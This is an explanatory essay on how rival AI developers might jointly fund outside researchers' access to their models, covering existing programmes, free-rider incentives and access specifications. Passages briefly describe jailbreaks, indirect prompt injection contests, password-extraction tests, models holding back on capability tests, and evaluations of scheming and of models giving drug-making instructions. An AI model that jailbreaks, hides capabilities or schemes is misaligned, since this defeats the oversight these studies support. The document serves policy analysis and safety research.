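# Pooled researcher access to AI models and the free-rider problem among developers

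## What a pooled researcher access scheme is

In a pooled researcher access scheme, several rival AI developers jointly fund or supply one organisation, the access body, through which outside researchers can study their models. Researcher access means both permission to study a model and the technical means to do so. It ranges from some free use of a commercial product to a copy of the model itself. Such schemes mainly concern frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose models are among the most capable of the day.

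Some AI companies keep their strongest models closed. Anyone can query these models through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets a researcher's own program send questions and collect the answers. The models stay on the company's machines, and the company decides who gets further access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers that training produced, and examine how the model works internally without permission.

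Research on a closed model therefore depends on the goodwill of the company that built it. Developers test their own models and can see more of their inner workings than outsiders can. But in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a Google-supported report, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) argue that speed and commercial pressure can still leave developers with blind spots.

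### What researchers ask for

API credit, which pays for a researcher's queries to a model, is the least a developer can give. Someone who wants to know whether a model gives worse medical advice in Yoruba than in English needs little else. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* lets researchers request up to $1,000 of credit, valid for a year on any publicly available model, and the company reviews requests once a quarter. Anthropic gives free credit for safety research and also excludes nonpublic and experimental models.

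The scheme also provides higher rate limits, the caps on how many requests an account can send in a given time. A study that asks ten thousand questions twenty times each, to see how much the answers vary, can reach the cap and stall with most of its credit unspent. OpenAI handles a higher limit as a separate request, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*.

Permission to test safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, takes almost no computing for the developer to grant, yet it is harder to get. Researchers have to attack safeguards to find out whether they hold, for instance by collecting a few hundred jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and checking which still work after an update. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids this without prior authorisation, and the company may suspend an account on suspicion. OpenAI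 lets researchers who lose their accounts appeal through its help centre. In a 2025 policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argued that such terms in effect threaten good-faith researchers with bans or legal action. The brief recommends a safe harbor, a written promise to leave good-faith testers alone if they keep to certain conditions. More than 350 people signed an open letter calling for one in 2024. HackerOne (2026), a security company, has since published a standard version for AI systems. Its definition of safe harbor covers authorisation and legal action, so a researcher would still want an explicit promise about their account.

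Fine-tuning means training the model further on data the researcher chooses. A typical study checks whether a small amount of this training removes the model's refusals. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) value fine-tuning because it reveals hidden behaviour and so gives a more reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

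When a released model refuses to help with a pathogen, a tester cannot tell whether it has the relevant knowledge. The tester can find out by using a "helpful-only" version, which was never trained to refuse. Developers guard this version because it would also help anyone planning a cyberattack.

Visible reasoning is the text that many models write to work through a problem before they answer. Companies often show customers only a summary of it. A tester needs the full text to judge whether a model that failed a dangerous-capability test could not do the task or held back.

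Access to unreleased models matters for studies that should inform the decision to release them, such as a test of whether a new model can break into computer networks unaided. *Early access for safety testing*, a December 2024 announcement from OpenAI, invited outside safety researchers to apply for such access. The time allowed for testing is usually short. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats twenty business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

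The most sensitive request is for the model's weights, or for a view of its internal activity that comes close to having them. A leak of the weights would give away the whole product. A researcher looking for the internal pattern that accompanies a lie needs one or the other. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a service that runs such experiments on large open-weight models but cannot reach closed ones like GPT-4 or Claude. *Structured access* (2022) describes one way to avoid the risk of a leak. The researcher sends the developer a tool that automates the analysis, and the developer runs it on the model and returns only the results.

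This order is rough, and experts do not agree on it. Charnock and colleagues put helpful-only versions and raw reasoning in their shallowest group, "black-box" access, because the tester still only sends questions and reads answers. Hurel and colleagues use the same scale but place raw reasoning one level deeper. Access to a helpful-only model is technically shallow but dangerous in practice, so technical depth is a poor guide to how reluctant a company will be to provide it. An access body would have to write its own definitions, or its members could supply different things under one name.

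### Who could arrange the access

Researchers now mostly apply to each developer separately. This needs no agreement between rivals, and a company can start a programme whenever it likes. But a study of four companies' models takes four applications, with four timetables and four sets of terms, and each company chooses who examines it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) compared ten programmes open to academics, six of them from frontier developers. Nine set out who could apply, but six didn't state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of use or results. A company's own programme may also give only limited access. OpenAI's safety fellows for 2026–27 get API credits but no access to internal systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

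A government body can arrange access instead. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation, connects researchers with computing power, data and models. Government Executive (2026), a trade publication, names NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft among its private partners. The pilot began in January 2024 and is now becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and that a five-year, $35 million award will fund an operations centre with a single national portal. Taxpayers pay to run the scheme, which spares the companies a large expense. The companies still choose what to contribute, and for closed models they make one of the cheaper contributions. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*,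 a guide for one university's staff, lists API credits for OpenAI and Anthropic.

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Its funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services alongside governments and charities. So rivals are willing to contribute to the same project, at least when a state institute runs it and the contribution is research funding.

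In a pooled scheme, competing developers pay for or supply the body that gives researchers access to their models. They can already talk through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. Proposals for shared access go back several years. *Structured access* suggested a central hub that would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who could use which functions. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggested that a body with several kinds of stakeholder could mediate researchers' access and decide how much they get. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an international AI Safety Project that would give researchers computing power and advanced models, but warned that it could struggle to get adequate access to those models.

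A pooled scheme could let one research team test four rivals' models under the same conditions and compare the results. It would also help developers. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside access takes up staff time on security measures and negotiating terms, and a shared body could do much of that work once for everybody. The drawback is that a researcher turned away by the shared body may have nowhere else to apply, whereas today a researcher turned away by one company can try another.

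### One application from start to finish

Existing programmes and proposals contain most of the steps a pooled scheme would need. Suppose a university team suspects that safeguards miss harmful requests when a user spreads them over a long conversation, and wants to test this on four companies' models.

The team sends the access body one proposal that states the question, the models, the level of access, the length of the study and the plan for keeping dangerous outputs secure. The body would vet the proposal once on behalf of all four companies, making the kind of checks OpenAI's reviewers make, such as whether a project fits the programme and whether the applicant and institution are genuine. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes handing this kind of review to trusted third parties, and cites the University of Michigan, which acted as go-between for researchers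 studying Meta's social media data. Each developer would probably keep some right to refuse a project or cut it off.

Once the team has signed the conditions, the body arranges the lowest level of access that can answer the research question. For this team, that means credits, higher rate limits and written permission to attack the safeguards, on accounts that close automatically when the study ends. The team's own university can still delay the work. Lavinda, who had won a 25-seat AI workspace for a research group, asked the university's IT service for clearance, as its policy required, and eighteen days later had received only an automated ticket. This is a single case reported by the researcher involved, but no access body could fix such a delay from outside.

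If the method works on three of the four models, the team has to tell their developers before it publishes, which is currently laborious. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and found forms that ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Companies that receive a report do not by default pass it on, even when the same flaw affects their competitors, so the researcher must write to each. The paper's own tool sends one report to several developers at once, and an access body could do the same routinely. The developers get a fixed time to repair the flaw, and then the team publishes. How long they get, and whether a company can ask for changes to the team's paper, have to be settled before the study starts, because afterwards the affected companies will know what they stand to lose.

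### The free-rider problem

Five households share a private lane full of potholes. Repairing it costs £1,000, and each household would gladly pay £200 to have it repaired. But all five can use the lane no matter who pays. Each can reason that if the other four go ahead, it will get a smooth lane for free, and if they do not, its own £200 will not be enough to fill the holes. When enough households reason this way, the lane does not get repaired, although all five would have been better off if everyone had paid.

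A free rider among AI developers is a firm that benefits from a joint effort without contributing its share. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe responsible development in general as a problem of this type, because companies tend to invest too little in what mostly benefits others. They think cooperation is more likely when firms trust each other, when all gain a lot if all cooperate and lose a lot if none does, when a firm risks little by going first, and when it gains little by cheating. A pooled access scheme makes going first risky, because a firm that opens its models pays for the access and may have its flaws reported in the press, while a rival that stayed out can read the same findings for free.

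The results are hard to keep from that rival, because researchers publish, and anyone can use a published method for breaking or repairing safeguards. Findings from one model are also often useful for others. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), entrants tried to hijack AI agents with instructions hidden in material the agents would read. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that beat weakly defended models mostly worked only on other weakly defended models. If that pattern holds generally, the best-defended member of a pool supplies the findings most useful to its competitors.

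Findings about one developer's model are not always as useful to other developers. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle payments, replayed 2,809 attacks on fourteen models at the test's middle levels. Of the 83 attacks that got an improper payment out of at least one model, 43 worked on only one, and none worked on more than five. Some findings are therefore worth far more to the firm that supplied the model than to anyone else, which gives that firm a selfish reason to pay for them.

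Public trust is even harder to divide among developers. Askell and colleagues note that buyers can seldom judge how safe a complex AI system is. People who cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one will tend to judge them together, so a scandal at one reduces trust in all of them, and good evidence of outside scrutiny increases trust in all of them, including those that refused it.

Gains like these are shared benefits, which reach every developer whether or not it is a member. A members-only benefit is one that the scheme can withhold from firms that do not join. Examples include earlier notice of flaws, a say in the research agenda, savings from shared vetting, and the right to tell customers and regulators that independent researchers examine the firm's models. The more of the scheme's value is members-only, the weaker the temptation to free-ride. But some of these benefits are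 awkward to withhold. If the access body knows of a serious flaw in a non-member's model and keeps quiet, it protects the incentive to join but leaves users exposed to the flaw, though they had no part in their company's decision not to join.

Whether rival developers can run such a scheme depends on four questions. Who will pay, when some of the benefits go to everyone? Which developers will stay out, and will the others continue without them? Can competitors lawfully decide together how outsiders may use their products? Will members keep providing access after the first embarrassing paper, or when they consider a new model too valuable to share?

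## What AI developers have pooled so far

Rival AI developers already share some things, and what they have shared is the best evidence of what they would share next. They have jointly funded safety research and exchanged information about threats to their models. Several supply credits to researchers through public programmes, and in 2025 two developers tested each other's models. But as of early December 2026, there is no jointly run body that gives researchers access to models, and no group of developers has announced one.

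### The Frontier Model Forum

Much of the sharing happens in the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. The Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined, which made six members. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member firms' fees fund it, a board of their representatives oversees it, and it does no lobbying.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–25 gives three criteria for joining. A firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must demonstrate a safety record through documents, review processes and research. It must also clearly intend to contribute, so the Forum can turn away a firm that would pay its fee and otherwise do nothing.

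Each member has one seat on the board. Most of the people in those seats work in policy, among them Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. An access scheme would also need the agreement of their colleagues who control the models and keep them secure.

The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Split equally, the 2025 revenue would have cost each member about $500,000. Programmes accounted for 55% of spending in one of those years and 61% in the other, and administration for most of the rest. The programmes consist largely of expert meetings and technical reports on subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

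### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum's four founding members and four philanthropic donors announced the AI Safety Fund, which would give over $10 million to independent researchers. The philanthropic donors were the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gives the total but not each donor's share.

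Earlier that year, the Forum's members had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. The Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. The companies therefore counted money for research towards a commitment that was at least partly about access.

The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund with an advisory committee that included experts from AI companies. For the first round, in 2024, it approached researchers directly instead of holding an open competition, and awarded $4 million to 12 recipients. They worked on tests for biological risks, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities and ways to spot deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

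Some of the fund's grantees built tests that a developer can run on its own models without giving outsiders access. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test uses 322 questions, with original micrographs and photographs, to measure how well a model can help someone fix practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts to measure how well a model can help with bacterial weapons. SecureBio's dataset is available to safety teams, regulators and academics, so a firm that paid nothing into the fund can probably use it too.

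The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, while the second round was still under way. The Forum took over the fund and in November 2025 awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, it chose them from over 100 proposals, about a year after the call for applications. An industry body whose board includes the corporate donors now manages money previously managed by an independent institute. Anyone who hires an outside administrator for an access body would do well to name a successor in advance.

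The Forum now puts the fund's size at $12 million. The two rounds used about $9.2 million, which leaves about $2.8 million before running costs. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research.

As far as the Frontier Model Forum has announced, grantees of the AI Safety Fund received only money. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited support to research on "deployed versions" of models, which customers can already use. A team that wanted a helpful-only version or an unreleased model would have had to negotiate with the company itself. At least one second-round project fits this limit. Apollo Research, a safety evaluation group, is building monitors that watch AI agents for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their users did not set. These monitors are "black box", so they do not need access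 to the model's inner workings.

There is also no sign that members have paid into the AI Safety Fund again. When the fund began, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) anticipated "additional contributions from other partners" and noted that the Packard Foundation had not yet formally committed its share. Three years later, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the same companies and philanthropies. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum after the launch, are not among them. The stated total rose from "over $10 million" to $12 million, which could reflect later gifts or just a more exact count.

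### The Alignment Project

Some of the same companies have since also contributed to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which had over £15 million when it began in July 2025. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic also promised computing resources. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the total rose to £27 million.

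OpenAI's share was £5.6 million, or $7.5 million. This grant is two and a half times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue and larger than the second round of the AI Safety Fund. If Amazon's credits count at face value, the two companies together promised up to $14 million, more than the AI Safety Fund has raised from all its donors. The credits probably cost Amazon less than that.

Part of the attraction may be that a company can join without negotiating with its rivals. The UK AI Security Institute had already found the applicants and reviewed their proposals. OpenAI explains in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money pays for more projects from that reviewed pool and does not influence the selection. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted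 101 and funded 60. An access body open to researchers worldwide could receive a similar number of applications, and somebody would have to pay the people who review them.

The institute described three of the winning projects in detail, and none appears to need internal access to a company's closed model. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system meant to be safe from the start. Economists at Yale and MIT are modelling the rules and incentives around AI systems, and a Stanford team is trying to make the results of training easier to predict.

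OpenAI's explanation of the grant suggests that the company likes this division of labour. It writes that frontier developers are in a unique position to do alignment research that "depends on access to frontier models and significant compute". It sees independent teams as valuable for exploratory and conceptual work that may not fit any one company's plans. A mathematician can indeed make progress on a theory of alignment without GPT-6. But outsiders find research on frontier models difficult partly because companies do not give them access, so the argument does little to justify withholding it.

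The Alignment Project's funding may not continue at this pace. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers promised a second round for summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute has since closed applications and says on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Rival developers have jointly supported two large research funds, but it is not yet clear that either can count on regular payments from them. An access body would need regular payments to keep staff and secure systems running between projects.

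### Credits for researchers

Developers also contribute model access, computing credits or staff time instead of money. The Alignment Project can offer its grantees API credits and cloud computing, and the NAIRR pilot in the United States offers credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

For researchers, the American pilot is the closest thing yet to a pooled scheme, because it offers models from several rival developers through one public programme. But the developers themselves have pooled very little, since each decides for itself what to contribute.

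Giving credits also suits the companies, because they provide computing time instead of cash, reveal nothing about how their models work, and may gain future customers.

### Information about threats

In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a working jailbreak or training data that an attacker has corrupted. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, including who is behind them and what methods they use. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with a biological weapon.

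The voluntary agreement gives members a lawful and secure way to tell each other about problems, but does not appear to oblige them to use it. By February 2026 members had used it, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, which mentions collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance on requests that could help either defenders or attackers, and to build datasets for testing how models respond to them.

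It is hard to judge how much this amounts to, because the update gives no count of the reports and does not break them down by company. One member could be supplying most of the material while the others read it. The Forum has good reasons to keep the details secret, since a list of working jailbreaks would help criminals. But preventing free-riding requires at least an internal record of who gives what, and there is no public sign that the Forum keeps one.

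Outside researchers are not part of the agreement, although the Forum's founding mandate was to share information with governments and civil society as well as within industry. The Forum plans to include more participants, starting with a pilot for frontier companies that are not members. These companies would get some of the benefits of membership without joining. Members presumably expect the benefit of hearing about more threats to outweigh the loss of an incentive for others to join.

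Members have also begun to agree on how to describe what they find. In late 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which sets out a system for rating jailbreaks that unlock a model's hacking abilities. The system combines scores for what a jailbreak makes possible, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026 and intends to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

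An access body could use both of these. If an outside team found a flaw that affected several companies, the body could report it through a channel the companies already trust, with a severity rating they already understand. The legal groundwork for such exchanges among competitors, including antitrust compliance, would also be partly in place.

### One exchange of model access

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic left out o3-pro because its testing tools did not work well with the interface that model required.

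OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other only shallow access. They tested only models that had already been released, and OpenAI reached Claude through the public API. As the main concession, each company relaxed some of its external safeguards, the filters around a model that would have interfered with the tests. This went modestly beyond what a customer gets, but independent safety researchers often struggle to obtain it.

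OpenAI looked at four kinds of behaviour:

- **Following the right instructions.** Testers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly. On a broader test of conflicts between a user's requests and the standing instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3.
- **Resisting jailbreaks.** The Claude models generally did worse than o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario they were level with o3 once the testers had corrected mistakes by the automatic grader.
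- **Avoiding false statements.** The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models refused less often and got more wrong.
- **Scheming.** The o3 and Sonnet 4 models had the lowest rates.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated scenarios for behaviour such as sabotage, flattery and help with misuse. It found no model seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). o3 did best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

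OpenAI and Anthropic, direct competitors, published unflattering findings about each other's models and their own, which suggests that developers will sometimes let a rival's findings appear in public. The comparison was rough, partly because, as OpenAI warned, each company knows its own models better. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations its staff had devised to defeat OpenAI's models, so they may have missed weaknesses particular to Claude. A neutral body could write one set of tests for everyone, and OpenAI concluded that more standardisation would make such exercises easier to repeat.

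Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that earlier that month Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. The companies still published their evaluations, but a company that depends on a competitor for access can evidently lose it at short notice.

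The exchange discouraged free-riding because each company gave access to its own models in return for access to the other's, and either could have stopped if the other had held back. That works well between two firms but becomes unwieldy with more. If all six members of the Forum wanted to test one another in this way, they would need fifteen separate agreements, whereas with a shared body each member would need only one. No outside researchers took part in the tests, so the exchange did not extend access beyond the two developers.

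### Which companies took part

Google and Meta have contributed to fewer of these efforts than OpenAI and Anthropic. The table leaves out the American credits because each company offers them to the government separately.

| Developer | AI Safety Fund | Information-sharing agreement | Alignment Project | 2025 joint evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No | Yes | Up to £5 million in cloud credits | No |
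| Anthropic | Money | Yes | Computing resources | Yes |
| Google | Money | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | Money | Yes | Funding | No |
| OpenAI | Money | Yes | £5.6 million | Yes |

All six signed the information-sharing agreement, whose benefits go only to members. Four gave to each of the research funds, whose published results any developer can use. This pattern is roughly what the free-rider problem predicts, though the evidence is thin. Amazon and Meta were not yet members when the AI Safety Fund began, and perhaps nobody asked them to contribute later. A company missing from one column may also pay for outside research in some other way.

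Six developers have signed an information agreement, but only two developers have exchanged model access. Planners should therefore be cautious about assuming that all six would join an access scheme.

### Access still comes from one company at a time

Developers' joint plans in 2026 concern standards and audits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Six companies have told the White House that each will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Neither step would by itself let a university team study a model.

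Individual companies have begun to offer deeper access than any joint effort has provided. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the same level of access as employees and kept no veto over what they publish (Linford 2026, *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight*). A month earlier OpenAI had promised to let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

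These offers could help a pooled scheme, because a company that has already given one outside group access to its systems has solved some of the security and legal problems that a shared body would raise. They could also make such a scheme less likely, since a developer that picks its own evaluators gets much of the credit for openness without having to reach an agreement with its rivals.

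## Choosing what goes into the pool

Rival developers could pool grant money, computing credits, model access and services. The services would include vetting applicants, drafting legal terms and running secure rooms, where researchers can work on sensitive material but cannot take copies away. Developers have some experience pooling money and credits, but very little pooling access or services.

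| Contribution | Cost to a member | Secrets it exposes | Can the scheme keep the gain from outsiders? | What researchers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money for grants | The sum pledged | None | Hardly, because grantees publish | Salaries, time and equipment |
| Computing credits | Usually less than face value | Few | Hardly, for the same reason | More queries to models already on sale |
| Model access | Staff time, security work, perhaps a delayed launch or a bad headline | From few to nearly all, depending on depth | Partly, because members can hear of flaws first | Studies that ordinary customers cannot run |
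| Shared services | Fees, which fall as more firms join | Almost none for vetting and legal terms, possibly many for secure rooms | Mostly, except for legal terms | Less paperwork and waiting, but no new access |

Money is the simplest contribution to pool. A company gives the amount it pledged and reveals nothing about its models. But grantees publish their results, so companies that gave nothing can use them too, and the scheme can offer its funders at most an early look. The AI Safety Fund has this weakness.

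A developer that gives away $100,000 of credits at list price might spend only $40,000 on chips and electricity, though the cost rises when researchers' queries crowd out paying customers. Credits expose few secrets, but someone with enough of a model's answers can train a cheaper copy on them, and Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft through ordinary queries as medium.

Access is harder to provide, mostly for reasons other than money. A company needs staff who know how to give outsiders limited entry to its systems, and Charnock and colleagues note that it may have few such people, who are already busy. Deeper access also reveals more about the model. Some testers ask for log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to each possible next word, because they can measure its behaviour more precisely with these than with its answers. With enough of them, a tester can work out part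 of the model's size and design. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's inner workings the riskiest kind of access. They also note that Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

A scheme can reserve some of the benefits of access for its members. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose a rule that developers receive safety information only if they contribute it. An access body could apply the same rule to its reports of flaws. Members would have this advantage until the researchers published, which might be long enough for them to fix their models before other developers knew what to fix.

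Services vary more than the table shows. Vetting and legal drafting require no knowledge of how a model works. A shared secure room would attract thieves because it would hold several rivals' secrets. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The body can exclude non-members from vetting by declining to vet their applicants, but anyone can copy a good contract once it is public.

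### Why access is harder to pool than money

Cash contributions are easier to verify than access. If each member owes $500,000, the access body can check its bank statement to see who has paid. But a member that owes "API access for approved researchers" can offer last year's model, set a rate limit too low for a serious study, or take two months to answer an email, and still truthfully report that it has met its obligation.

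This can happen without bad faith. A security team whose job is to prevent leaks will tend to pick the cautious setting, and engineers will help customers before they help researchers. But firms also have an incentive to under-supply access. Doing so saves money, as underpaying a grant fund would, and it also lowers the chance that somebody finds an embarrassing flaw in the firm's product.

Companies can also change their minds with each new model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic had not confirmed its reasons, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. UK AISI had earlier praised both Anthropic and OpenAI for in-depth access that included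 non-public tools and details of their safeguards. An access body that relies on goodwill can lose access in the same way, even if it has a good working relationship with the developer.

### A minimum specification

A scheme can prevent most under-supply by specifying in writing the minimum that counts as access. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for that minimum, and companies decide case by case. Members could start from the access levels that Charnock and colleagues define, which cover the features a tester can use. The specification also has to cover how new the model is and how quickly the company responds. The figures below are illustrative.

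| Term | Minimum | How the access body checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model age | The firm's most capable model on general sale, within 30 days of launch, with no change of version during a study | Compares answers from a research account and an ordinary paid account |
| Limits | The rate limit of a large business customer, and at least 300,000 requests per project | Runs a timed batch of queries every month |
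| Response time | A decision within 10 working days, and technical help within three | Sends every application itself and records the dates |
| Features | Full reasoning text, log-probabilities and a switch for the safety filters | Runs a short script that uses each feature |

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the body would send a few hundred questions to both accounts many times and compare the spread of answers, with the filters set the same way on each. A large gap would suggest that researchers were getting a weaker model. Unreleased models have no public version to compare with, so for those the body would have to rely on a signed statement from the company and perhaps an occasional inspection.

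Studies before release need their own rule on how long testers get. Charnock and colleagues find that testers with three weeks or less can usually catch only obvious problems, since they cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. But a longer window delays release, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that testers end up studying a different version from the one it launches. The specification should require the company to hand over the updated version and allow some extra days to repeat the main tests.

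To enforce the terms, the body could credit a member with a project only if the member met all of them. A member that fell short could owe cash instead, at a price fixed in advance, which would make access a little more like money. Some exceptions are reasonable. For example, a member that finds its new model can help people make biological weapons has good grounds for withholding a version without safeguards. It could give the body its reasons in writing, and the body could publish the number of exceptions each member has claimed.

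The members would write the specification, and the most reluctant firm would push for the lowest standard. That is probably the most serious weakness of this approach, though a low standard would still be better than none. A firm could also meet every listed term and skimp on something unlisted, such as documentation. Ratings from researchers at the end of each project would catch some of this. The list would need revising about once a year, since few people in 2023 would have thought to include reasoning text.

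### Two members that meet the same duty

Suppose the scheme has no specification, and its rules require only that each member give every approved project three months of API access to a frontier model. The university team that wants to spread harmful requests over long conversations has written 1,000 ten-turn conversations. It plans to run each one 20 times because the answers vary, which comes to 200,000 requests per model.

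Member A replies within a week. It offers its newest model at 2,000 requests a minute and lets the team switch off the safety filters. The whole study takes less than two hours to run, so the team can spend the rest of the three months following up on its findings.

Member B offers a model that it launched fourteen months ago and has since replaced. It allows 2,000 requests a day and keeps the filters on. At that rate the study would take 100 days, which is longer than the three-month access period. Member B also starts that period on the date of the application and takes nine weeks to reply. The team has four weeks left, enough for 56,000 requests, or five full runs instead of twenty.

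Fewer runs make the results less precise. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the team tries it *n* times, the typical error in the measured success rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an attack that works half the time, the error is about 11 percentage points with twenty runs and 22 with five. On Member B's model, the team could not reliably tell a conversation that works half the time from one that works 30% of the time.

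The other losses are worse. The team's findings apply to a model that few people still use, and when an attack fails, the team cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it. Yet the scheme's annual report lists each member as having supported one project. Member A has paid more and taken a greater risk of bad publicity, so without a specification it has good reason to behave like Member B the following year. Under the specification above, Member B would fail on every row and earn no credit.

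### The Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes

One earlier project tried to let outsiders study several companies' systems without moving the data. In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. The leaders of New Zealand and France responded with the Christchurch Call, a joint commitment by governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Its supporters promised, among other things, to examine whether their algorithms steer people towards such content.

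*Update on the Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content* (2023), a paper from the New Zealand prime minister's department, lists sensitive data, legal barriers and ethical problems among the obstacles to outside checks. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter launched the Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes to overcome these obstacles. They worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes free software called PySyft. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined.

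*OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes how the technique works:

1. The company installs a PySyft server on its own cloud computers and loads the data that researchers want to study.
2. A researcher receives mock data with the same structure as the real data but invented contents, and uses them to write and test an analysis.
3. The researcher submits the finished code. The company's staff read it when they have time and approve or reject it.
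4. The server runs the approved code on the real data.
5. The researcher gets only the result, with a little random noise added to protect the people in the data.

The noise follows a method called differential privacy, under which adding or removing one person's records can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The company chooses the total ε, known as the privacy budget, and each query uses up part of it. When the budget runs out, the researcher can run no more queries. For a simple count to which each person adds at most one, the usual method with an ε of 0.1 adds noise of about ten. That hardly matters in a count of two million, but it ruins a count of fifteen. People drawn into violent extremism are a small group, so the noise most distorts the results the Initiative most wanted.

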